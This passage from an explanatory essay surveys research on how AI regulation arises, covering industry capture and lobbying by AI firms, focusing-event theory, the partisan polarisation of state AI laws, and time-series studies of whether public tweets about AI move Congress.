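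Talk of catastrophe is not among the 11 narratives the researchers list, even though 26 of the articles come from the five months around the Bletchley summit, when such talk was at its height. The list fits the accusation about innovation and the race much better than the one about fear. But the researchers were looking for arguments that excuse weak oversight, so they could easily have missed an executive who warned of extinction while asking for a licence requirement.

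The numbers are also less reliable than they look. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The researchers found lobbying in 40% of the 25 articles from their own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. They also count a government's repetition of an industry argument as a mechanism of capture, which assumes that the government got the argument from the company. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and say it cannot show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation.

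### What policy experts reported in early 2024

Much of what lobbyists do leaves no public record, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who might have seen it. Kevin Wei conducted the 17 interviews in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees, mostly in the United States, included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

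| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems, remedies and measures officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence through research funding and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management: withholding some facts and promoting others | 9 |
| Status: deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
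| Media capture: influence through the press | 7 |

The high figure for agenda-setting is the strongest support for the industry view from people close to policymaking. Interviewees reported that companies regularly told policymakers that avoiding regulation was necessary to win an arms race with China. They also said companies presented safety and innovation as alternatives and offered their own voluntary policies as the natural starting point for law. The flood of documents that worried Wagner came up in only one interview. Interviewees more often complained that companies disclosed too little, for instance about their training data.

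Interviewees also discussed private influence. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, where they know far more than their opponents and other groups feel they are losing. Wei and colleagues add that many firms that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. That makes influence plausible, but a company of Microsoft's size might have had two seats anyway.

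Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that this was happening. One said developers did not yet have enough of a business to protect. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered because a single training run might cost a billion dollars, which would keep out most rivals by itself. So the interviewees, though otherwise suspicious of the industry, gave little support to the popular accusation of 2023 that companies wanted heavy rules to shut out competitors.

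All of this is expert opinion. The table shows what well-placed people believed companies were doing, but it does not measure how often it worked. Wei showed interviewees a list of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have affected their answers. The interviewees also named 14 goals that regulation should serve, which shows how hard it would be to prove that a regulation departs from the public interest. Most of them did not believe that American AI policy was already captured.

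Industry influence over research may also affect which harms count as safety problems. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers from the main AI conferences of 2025 and found 10 on threats to thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots. They list five likely reasons for the small number. One is that academics follow the industry's priorities, and another is that toxic language is easier to detect than a slow loss of skill.

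### Safety research as a reason to wait

A company can talk seriously about safety while arguing against a law. Yew and Judge (2025) examine this in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, using a framework that legal scholar Tim Wu developed in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Wu distinguished two ways to reduce the burden of a law. One is to avoid it, as file-sharing services tried to do by designing around copyright, and the other is to get it changed, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies now use technology for both purposes.

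Their example of avoidance is synthetic data, which a model generates and developers can use to train another model. Companies say it protects privacy. It also lets them argue that laws on personal data do not apply, because the records no longer describe real people.

Yew and Judge argue that companies change the law through evaluations, the tests that measure whether a model has dangerous abilities. Leading developers have published voluntary promises to add certain protections if tests show that a model can do certain dangerous things. These promises are credible only if the tests are rigorous, and the companies describe the tests as rigorous. When legislators propose binding rules, however, companies stress how immature the tests are. OpenAI called the science of AI risk evaluation "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the American government. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,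 wrote to California that this immaturity was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In Yew and Judge's account, more research then makes the tests more credible, which makes voluntary promises look sufficient. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a wildfire of fuel.

Officials can help industry shape the story. The British AI institute often keeps its test results private, citing security and intellectual property, so its involvement may reassure the public without exposing a company to much scrutiny. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having AI judge outputs against written principles, "ensures" that a system follows those principles, which turned a claim about how the system is trained into a claim that it complies.

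Yew and Judge study how the safety techniques affect regulation, which falls short of proving capture in the strict sense. They do not argue that the techniques fail or that companies adopt them in bad faith. The tests were also immature. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and gave this as a reason to fund the science alongside a testing and auditing regime. A year later he used much the same fact to argue for caution. The fact is compatible with either policy, so a better sign of sincerity is whether companies accept binding rules as the tests improve.

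### Companies in every stream

*Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) argues that the largest technology companies are now active in all three of Kingdon's streams: problems, policies and politics. According to a National University of Singapore poster on this work, academics and journalists normally help define problems, while consultants and administrators work on policies. Large technology companies fund or employ people in both groups, and they lobby politicians. The paper adds a fourth stream, technology, which these companies also dominate because they decide what the systems can do and when the public sees them. In this sense, OpenAI created a focusing event when it released ChatGPT.

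This explains how one firm could influence both a risk narrative and a law without any conspiracy. But companies can be present in every stream without succeeding, and the theory does not show how often they get what they want. In an August 2026 feature from NUS, Araz Taeihagh said he and his colleagues had expected more clashes between companies and governments but found "symbiosis" instead. Governments want AI for their own work, and Taeihagh noted that spending on AI drove roughly half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025.

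That finding is a problem for a theory of capture. A finance minister who sees such figures may spare the industry from regulation without being lobbied. The companies would benefit because they matter to the economy, not because they influenced the minister. Taeihagh also stressed that public institutions are far from passive and that a public backlash can still block the companies.

### Warnings older than the companies

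The simplest reply to the accusation about fear is that the warnings predate OpenAI and Anthropic. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made the argument widely known, in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman was running a start-up investment firm when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He called for government regulation a few days later. Many of the most prominent warnings since then have come from academics, such as Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

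This chronology rules out the idea that companies invented the risk as marketing, but they may still have helped make it famous. A prime minister might hear an argument that philosophers have discussed for decades only when the head of a rich company repeats it. The chronology is also little evidence of motive, since Altman could have sincerely believed in the danger in 2015 and still found the belief useful in 2023.

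A second reply is that the industry has no single story. In 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic were asking for oversight of the most capable models, while IBM and Meta campaigned against such rules. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reported that IBM had about ten full-time lobbyists working on AI and that Meta had thirty lobbyists. At that point, the companies spreading alarm were largely not the ones fighting the rules. The accusers also had interests of their own, since Meta was giving its models away and Andreessen had start-ups to protect, so both stood to lose from a licensing system. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such accusations for this reason.

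Capture is possible even when firms disagree, since Stigler's theory predicts that established firms and challengers will want different rules. But the disagreement makes "industry" a poor explanation for any particular law unless the accuser can say which firms won. Sacks named Anthropic, which replied that it had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The 2025 California law on frontier models, which Anthropic endorsed, places its main duties only on developers above that threshold. Such a law is very unlikely to keep out start-ups, though it may still burden a rival of similar size to Anthropic.

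### From licences to pre-emption

The companies' requests to legislators are a better test, because they can be compared over time. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that regulation was essential. He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a new agency that would license the development of AI above a certain capability level and could withdraw the licence. He also said the rules should not hold back small companies and open-source developers. Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month. In his July testimony, Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks.

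A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was an early chance to act on these warnings. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and submit to audits, with penalties if their models caused catastrophic harm. This was less than Altman had asked of Congress, since the bill required no licence, but OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level. That same month, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let a federal institute test their models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contrasts those agreements with the response to SB 1047, writing that large parts of the industry pushed back with all their might when California tried to impose a narrow duty. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill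 in September.

By 2025 OpenAI's requests had changed direction. In a March submission to the White House, the company asked for preemption, a federal rule that would override state AI laws, in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. It gave competition with China as a main reason. When Altman testified before the Senate again in May, Ted Cruz, a Republican opposed to regulation, asked him how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be to winning the AI race. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, but Altman himself had proposed something close to required approval before release two years earlier.

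Anthropic's position changed less. Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, when most of the industry wanted one, and in January 2026 he was still calling for laws that would make developers disclose their safety practices. But a disclosure law would require less of developers than the testing and auditing regime he recommended in 2023. His proposal also resembles what one of Wei's interviewees predicted, that large companies would favour turning their existing practices into law so that competitors had to match them. Legislators would also arrive at a disclosure law if they chose the measure that drew the fewest objections.

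OpenAI lobbied against strict rules when it could have had them, which counts heavily against the accusation that it used fear to obtain them. Its record does fit the accusation about innovation and the race from 2025 onwards. OpenAI also supported regulation in general terms in 2023 but opposed an actual bill in 2024, which suggests that its earlier support committed it to little. There are more charitable readings. Fifty state laws are harder to follow than one federal law, the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown in January 2025 that the American lead was small, and the new president disliked regulation. A company that wanted influence in Washington had good reason to adopt his vocabulary. If OpenAI did so for that reason, politicians were shaping the industry's story.

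The administration also moved away from the position that OpenAI had come to accept. In spring 2026, Trump officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency. In May, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House began to revive government review of powerful models before their release, a Biden-era idea that its own officials had mocked. It was considering a working group of officials and technology executives to examine how the review might work. The companies would be involved, but the government was now discussing a form of the oversight that Altman had warned against in his answer to Cruz a year earlier.

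## The view that incidents, institutions and parties decide

A third view explains AI regulation by events, such as the security incidents of 2026, and by the institutions that had to respond. People who hold this view accept that campaigners and lobbyists are active, but both are active nearly all the time, so their efforts cannot easily explain why a rule passes in one year and not another, or in one state and not its neighbour. For example, the White House's return to government review in spring 2026 is hard to explain by what the largest companies were asking for, or by extinction warnings that were by then three years old.

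### When an incident changes policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland has developed the role of incidents most fully. Kingdon had used "focusing event" for disasters, for symbols that suddenly catch on, and for officials' personal experiences. Birkland limited the term to disasters. His 1997 definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), describes a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, concentrates that harm on a place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public almost simultaneously. He called such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract.

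Several supposed turning points for AI do not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Watching *Mission: Impossible* was a personal experience for Biden. ChatGPT's release was sudden and widely known, but it injured no identifiable community, and OpenAI chose the date, whereas Birkland means events that the main participants do not control. Job losses and dependence on chatbots build up gradually, more like an epidemic. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even Covid-19 was not a classic focusing event, since experts had expected a pandemic and it was neither sudden nor limited to one area. Officials usually learn of such problems through accumulating statistics.

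In Birkland's original theory, from the 1990s, a disaster exposes a failed policy, people who want change gain an argument, and officials look for the cause and try to remove it. *After Disaster*, his comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, includes the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill off Alaska. After the spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named specific spills, while oil companies' representatives testified less often and talked about spills in general. The accident ended a long deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

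In a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) called this theory "rather mechanistic". He now thinks a disaster prompts many explanations before anyone narrows them down. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents, indifferent communities and underfunded school programmes. Members of Congress repeated much the same range of stories as the news media. But the constitution makes it hard for them to restrict entertainment, local governments run the schools, and the gun lobby blocked gun control. Congress settled on harsher penalties for school shooters and money for school security, which were among the few things it could enact.

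The attacks of 11 September 2001 had a similar aftermath. The hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and broke into cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but advocates also revived a wide range of older proposals on aviation security. Conservatives had wanted for years much of what became the Patriot Act, which expanded police and intelligence powers. The official commission on the attacks reported in 2004, long after the main laws had passed.

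According to DeLeo and colleagues, an event has more influence on policy if it is sudden and severe, and if people frame it in a way that points to particular remedies. Its influence also depends on which agencies and statutes already exist, and on whether the problem falls within one policy area or several. A single event is seldom enough to open a policy window. Windows more often open after a government has seen the same problem several times or has watched its neighbours deal with it.

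Even a famous accident may get credit for a change that was already under way. Baumgartner and Jones, whom Birkland cites, found that the closed circle of officials promoting nuclear energy had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant that many people believe ended the growth of American nuclear power. The industry presented the accident as a success, arguing that the plant's layers of safety equipment had worked.

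### How institutions filter an issue

Existing law affects how Congress responds to public concern, as it did after Columbine. Committee jurisdiction also matters, because it determines which politicians handle a bill first and which groups they are used to hearing from. For example, a single joint committee of Congress once dominated nuclear policy with a friendly agency. When several committees came to share the subject, critics had more committees to appeal to.

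Legislative calendars matter because attention fades while legislators wait. Some American state legislatures do not meet every year, and a bill usually has to wait for the next session. This delay favours opponents of change, who only have to hold out until the pressure eases. Birkland observes, for example, that after school shootings the National Rifle Association condemns hasty action and accuses its opponents of exploiting a tragedy.

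The best evidence on party control also comes from gun policy. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from the fifty states between 1990 and 2014. Because the timing of a mass shooting has little to do with a legislature's existing plans, the researchers could compare changes in states that had a shooting with changes in states that did not. Legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a shooting. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled. Luca and colleagues found no significant change in the laws that Democratic legislatures passed.

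They also found no overall increase in laws that tightened restrictions, except after shootings that killed ten or more people, a result based on only eleven cases. The findings on direction are less certain than the finding on bills, because the readers who classified the laws disagreed about nearly half of them. Even so, the findings suggest that a shocking incident does not necessarily lead to stricter rules. The shootings put guns on the agenda, but the party in power strongly influenced whether the law became stricter or looser.

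### How AI became a partisan issue

American parties had settled positions on guns long before 1990 but had none on AI until recently. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how the parties began to form positions on AI. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also reviewed the hearings, testimony and votes behind four of the five cases of AI regulation that states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

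In the survey, the parties were similarly concerned about AI in general but disagreed about regulation and police use. Asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, rather than something innovators could easily handle. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to something softer, compared with 38% of Republicans, and 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

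The laws show how agreement turned into division:

| Law | What it required | What the debate stressed | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that scores defendants before trial | Public access to documents about the software, including trade secrets | Transparency, after sponsors gave up a ban on bias | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Notice to candidates and their consent | Privacy and a light burden | Support from both parties |
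| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the same law | Employers' reports on applicants' race and ethnicity | Bias, and the cost to small firms | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Insurers' own tests and reports | Racial discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | A pause on some public purchases, and interim rules | Several harms, with bias among them | Republicans divided |

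Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the issue falls under. Racial bias was the clearest trigger in these debates, because the parties already disagreed about race. Complaints about secret software were newer, and Republicans could make them without conceding anything in an old argument.

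Strictness alone does not explain the votes. Colorado's insurance law had no enforcement but split the parties, while its much stricter facial recognition law won Republican votes. The two bills also drew different witnesses. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified on that bill. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. The police were divided. The bill also covered schools, which made the debate less about crime.

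Jacobson and colleagues call this last tactic "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and ways of thinking that has developed around a subject such as policing or insurance. AI touches many subjects, so advocates can look for the subsystem where their opponents are weakest. In Idaho, the Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, presented his bill as a defence against intrusive technology rather than as a criminal justice reform.

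Idaho also complicates the argument about industry. Jeff Clayton, who headed a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting the bill. These companies earn money when defendants need bail, and risk-scoring software could let more defendants go home without it. An industry did help obtain the rule, but it wanted regulation because AI might displace it.

The study partly supports the third view. Legislators voted unanimously on much the same technology in one legislature and along party lines in another, depending on the committee and the witnesses. But Chaney gained votes by changing his account of the problem from bias to secrecy, so stories mattered inside the legislature, whether or not the public heard them. Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they could not measure how often partisan conflict killed a bill. Their cases also predate ChatGPT. They expect agreement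 to become rarer as AI companies organise their lobbying and legislators move from requiring notices to making costlier demands.

### What federal agencies did with ethics

Agencies filter issues by interpreting them in light of their existing duties. For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 strategic documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 (about 2,300 pages) that the federal government had gathered on AI.gov. He recorded the problems, remedies, frames and events each paragraph mentioned.

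Campaigners for AI ethics had won attention. Ethics came up in 57 of the documents, almost as many as innovation (59) and far more than geopolitics (37). But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in only 12 and geopolitics in 4. Ethical language appeared mostly in introductions and mission statements, and less often where officials proposed something specific. The most common "problem" in the documents was how to realise AI's benefits.

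Officials also tended to treat ethics as a means to other ends. The Commerce Department saw bias as a commercial problem, warning that suspicions of it could slow society's acceptance of AI. The Congressional Research Service raised ethics in the context of military competition, telling Congress that America's rivals might have fewer ethical qualms about military AI. Some agencies, including parts of the military, went further in addressing ethics, and Schiff acknowledges that turning a broad principle into an engineering standard may be how ethics becomes practical.

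Officials cited incidents less often than ethics. Nearly 96% of the focusing events they cited were economic, technical or geopolitical. They hardly mentioned scandals over biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes, or warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

Schiff suggests several reasons. Officials preferred problems with a technical fix, such as privacy, and avoided remedies that challenged American attitudes to the market, such as redistribution. Agencies also stayed within their remits. The road safety agency, for example, could take up the safety of driverless cars but had no obvious way to address inequality. These explanations are tentative, since Schiff coded all the documents himself. Most of the documents also came from executive agencies, so they may not show whether scandals influenced senators.

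### Whether an incident needs a story first

Schiff's result conflicts with an earlier claim by Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), that high-profile incidents had driven shifts in AI policy. They gave the Illinois interview law as one example, but Jacobson and colleagues describe no scandal behind that law, which left its House committee without debate or witnesses. Either the incidents influenced policy in ways that weren't visible, or Stix and Maas overstated their influence.

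A more basic objection is that an incident's effect on policy depends on how people interpret it. People who fear catastrophic AI often speak of a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that would alert governments in time. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* rejects this hope, arguing that people recognise a warning only if they already have an account of what it would mean. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. Even that might not lead to limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because the AI involved would be much weaker. A government could reasonably tighten control of laboratories instead.

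Supporters of this view reply that stories without incidents often fail too. Aviation experts knew about lax security long before 2001, and Congress was deadlocked over oil spills until a tanker hit a reef. *Warning shots* calls such comparisons misleading because a single AI incident could kill everyone. It argues that politicians who understood this would not wait for a disaster, so public statements might be enough to move them. This is a reason for politicians to act early, but weak evidence that they will. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in 2023 and still declined to legislate.

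To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases where one of the proposed causes is absent. They could select AI incidents by the harm done, not by fame, and see which ones led to bills. If equally harmful incidents led to bills only where campaigners already had an explanation ready, the narrative was necessary. Existing databases are poorly suited to this because they are unlikely to include incidents that no journalist noticed.

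Luca and colleagues found that each extra hour of television news about guns after a shooting was associated with 13% more gun bills. But deadlier shootings also get more coverage, so the deaths may have moved legislators. A cleaner test would compare similar incidents that received different coverage by chance, such as when one happened during an election or a war. Researchers could also look for proposals that failed before an incident and passed unchanged afterwards, and compare them with proposals that no such incident followed. American states are a promising place to try this because dozens of legislatures learn of the same AI incident on the same day, and many are controlled by the same party.

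## Whether public attention moves politicians' attention

When news of an AI incident reaches dozens of legislatures on the same day, politicians hear about both the incident and the public's reaction to it. Some researchers have tried to isolate the reaction by counting how much citizens and politicians talk about a subject each day or week and checking who starts first. Most of this work concerns politics in general. The main study of AI is Schiff's, which supplied the frames of innovation, ethics and competition. Schiff compared the American public, Congress and the *New York Times* from January 2017 to December 2019.

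### Five million tweets

Schiff compared 4,895,518 tweets carrying the hashtag #AI with 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. Few members took much interest in AI at the time. Schiff found Twitter (now X) accounts for 639 of the 645 people who served in Congress during the study period. Roughly one in 750 of their about 1.1 million tweets concerned AI, and fewer than half of the members ever mentioned it.

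Schiff then sorted the tweets by keyword. A tweet with "bias", "privacy" or "harm" counted towards the ethics frame, one with "growth", "invest" or "productivity" towards innovation, and one with "China", "arms race" or "military" towards competition. A tweet could count towards several frames or none. To test the keywords, he classified 1,000 random tweets from the public and 1,000 from Congress by hand. The keywords seldom picked up the wrong tweets, but they missed about 30% of the public's tweets on ethics. Warnings of extinction had no frame of their own, and words such as "fear", "threat" and "humanity" put them under ethics, together with complaints about racial bias in software.

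The public and Congress framed AI differently. About 19% of the public's tweets used the innovation frame and 5% the ethics frame, while each frame appeared in 28% of Congress's tweets. Between early 2017 and the end of 2019, the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half of Congress's AI tweets, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% of the public's. A matching shift among people who used the hashtag therefore does not explain why members of Congress turned towards ethics. Schiff suspects that those people differ from the smaller circle of academics and campaigners who specialise in AI ethics.

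### How the two methods work

AI became a bigger subject for nearly everyone between 2017 and 2019, so a simple comparison of the two sets of tweets would find a link even if neither group influenced the other. A week with many tweets about AI also tends to be followed by another. Schiff used two standard techniques to deal with these problems.

One is a regression with ARIMA errors (the letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average). The basic equation is:

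*y<sub>t</sub>* = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*x<sub>t</sub>* + *ε<sub>t</sub>*

*y<sub>t</sub>* is the number of AI tweets Congress sent in week *t*, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the number the public sent that week, and *ε<sub>t</sub>* is the part of *y<sub>t</sub>* that the public's tweets don't explain. In most of his models, Schiff replaced the weekly totals with the change from one week to the next, which removes steady growth. He also let the unexplained part of one week carry over into the next, which accounts for runs of busy weeks. β<sub>1</sub> measures whether Congress tweeted unusually often about AI in the weeks when the public did.

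Schiff used the other technique, vector autoregression (VAR), to predict each group's tweets or articles in a given week from what all three groups had written in the previous two weeks. The public leads Congress, in the statistical sense, if the public's past tweets improve the forecast for Congress. A researcher can then use the equations to simulate a sudden burst of public tweets and trace what Congress does afterwards. If the public's count jumped in the first week of May and Congress's in the second, the regression would miss the connection because it compares only counts from the same week, but the VAR could detect it.

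### A tweet and a half a week

In the regression, a rise of one standard deviation in public tweets (a swing of typical size) was associated with 1.49 more congressional tweets about AI that week. That is a 22.4% increase over the weekly congressional average of 6.66 that Schiff reports. But his total of 1,477 tweets over three years implies an average of about 9.5 a week, which would make the increase about 16%.

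The table shows the results by frame. A surge is a rise of one standard deviation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, meaning chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty.

| Subject of the messages | Congress's weekly average | Extra tweets by Congress when the public's surge | The same, as a percentage | Rise in Congress's tweets when *New York Times* coverage surges | Rise in the public's tweets when Congress's surge |
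|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4%* | 13.1%* | 2.4%* |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2%* | 18.0%* | 1.7%* |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 13.6% | 2.8% |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% |

The VAR results were similar. Earlier tweets by the public accounted for about 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's AI tweets, and earlier *New York Times* articles for 4 to 5%. Congress and the *Times* accounted for only 1 or 2% of the variation in the public's tweets. The link between the public's tweets and Congress's was stronger among the 42 members who had tweeted about AI at least ten times.

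Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress on AI, but only when people discuss AI in general or its economic side. He also tested whether the public had a special influence on ethics and found no sign of it. In his earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), he attributed even less influence to the public, writing that it did not appear to play a key role in directing attention to ethics or in shaping concrete solutions, and that experts mainly drove the agenda.

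Most public warnings about AI would fall under ethics, so a finding that Congress ignored ethical concerns would count against the idea that such warnings drive policy. But the evidence for that finding is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The estimate for ethics is a 13.1% rise, well above zero, and Congress sent only about two tweets a week on the subject, so random variation could easily hide a real effect. The estimates for ethics and innovation differ by a fifth of a tweet a week, which is about the size of the uncertainty in either one. Schiff himself allows that the public may have had some influence here.

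The method may also have removed the effect that campaigners hope for. It looks only at changes from one week to the next, so it can detect the effect of a burst of outrage but not of three years of patient argument. Congress's interest in ethics grew slowly over the whole period, and a slow cause would barely show up in these results.

The estimated effect of public tweets is close to zero for the competition frame. Yet competition grew from almost none of the AI tweets by members of Congress to about a quarter. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, one of its few concrete decisions on AI in those years. The clearest case of Congress acting on a narrative about AI therefore involved the frame on which public tweets had the least visible effect.

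### Who moved first

Schiff treats Congress's weak effect on the public as some evidence that a third factor, such as a scandal or a new product, wasn't moving both groups. If it were, he would expect the effects in each direction to be about equally strong, but he found 22.4% for the public's effect on Congress and 2.4% for Congress's effect on the public.

However, the percentages are a poor guide to which group influences the other. Suppose a hot day brings two extra customers to a kiosk that normally serves ten, and twenty extra to a supermarket that normally serves a thousand. The kiosk's trade rises by 20% and the supermarket's by 2%, but the supermarket hasn't influenced the kiosk. Similarly, Congress posts about seven tweets a week against the public's 31,000, so even a few extra tweets from Congress are a large percentage increase.

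Schiff's regression compares how much the public and Congress talked about AI within the same week, so running it in either direction mostly tests the same correlation. The probability of finding so strong a link by chance is similar in both directions, at 0.003 when the public is the supposed cause and 0.002 when Congress is. The regression shows that the two groups talked about AI in the same weeks, but it provides little evidence about which group started.

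The VAR's advantage is that it uses past weeks to forecast later ones. But Schiff reports in an appendix that the effects shrank and were no longer significant when he left out the same week and looked only at delays of one, two or three weeks. Other tests also suggested that changes within the same week mattered more than earlier ones. The curves that trace the effects of a burst of tweets also depend on an assumption about which group moves first when two groups move in the same week.

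Schiff defends the weekly comparison by arguing that politicians respond to news within days. He may well be right, and he had too few congressional tweets to use daily counts. But weekly totals don't show the order of events within a week. If a committee announces a hearing on Monday and users of the hashtag discuss it on Tuesday, the totals are the same as if the users had spoken first. Schiff also left incidents out of his models, so a product launch that excited everyone at once would appear in his results as public influence.

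### Which public Congress follows

Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used daily counts, which let them look more closely at the order of events. They studied 651,116 tweets by members of Congress in 2013 and 2014, and divided the public into groups. About 25,000 randomly chosen users represented the general public, and 10,000 users who followed at least one of five large news outlets represented the attentive public. The researchers also took 10,000 supporters of each party, defined as people who followed at least three of its members of Congress and none from the other party.

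A computer program grouped words that tended to occur together into 100 topics, many of them about holidays and anniversaries. Barberá and colleagues based their conclusions on 46 political issues, such as gun violence and the minimum wage, though Schiff and others cite the study as covering 100 topics. None of the 46 issues was AI. Barberá and colleagues then used a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model that in this case predicted each day's values from those of the previous seven days.

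Members of Congress followed the public's attention to issues more than they led it, and they followed their own supporters most. A one-day rise of ten percentage points in the share of Democratic supporters' tweets about an issue predicted a total rise of about three points in the share from Democrats in Congress over the next fifteen days. A similar rise among the attentive public predicted about 2.25 points, and among the general public 2 points. Republicans in Congress responded about as strongly to their own supporters, but a similar rise among the general public predicted only 1.5 points for them.

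Barberá and colleagues conclude that politicians rarely follow the general public, more because ordinary users seldom turn to politics than because politicians respond weakly when they do. A two-point response to a ten-point shift in the general public's attention is not much smaller than a three-point one, but the general public's attention almost never shifts by ten points. This may matter for AI, because ChatGPT gave ordinary people an unusual reason to talk about a technical subject. If the same pattern held in 2023, Congress would have noticed the public's interest in AI. Members were also slightly more responsive to the general public in 2014, an election year, than in 2013.

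Schiff found that the public leads politicians on AI, which he reads as partly contradicting this study. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the public he measured, people who use the hashtag #AI on Twitter, is an attentive one. He says these users are likely to be younger, better educated, more urban and more often male than Americans in general, but defends the choice because they also resemble people who vote, attend hearings and write to their representatives. They are therefore a reasonable sample of the people politicians hear from, but a poor sample of the people AI may affect. Counting hashtags also doesn't distinguish a worried parent's tweets from those of a consultant advertising a conference.

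Barberá and colleagues found that news outlets led Congress more than they followed it, and that the outlets' choice of subjects followed party supporters more closely than ordinary users. A concern that excites committed partisans can therefore reach politicians directly or through the news. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, similarly reports that American state legislators respond to people in their own states and to national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans at home. The underlying study, *Bottom Up?*, draws on more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021.

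This helps explain why AI had so little political weight before 2023. Members of Congress follow their own party's supporters most, and neither party's supporters had taken up the issue. Barberá and colleagues call their findings descriptive because even daily counts do not rule out confounding.

### An experiment with emails

Counting tweets can't show what politicians would have done if the public had kept quiet. An experiment can address this by randomly assigning different messages to different politicians. In one such experiment, in late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023).

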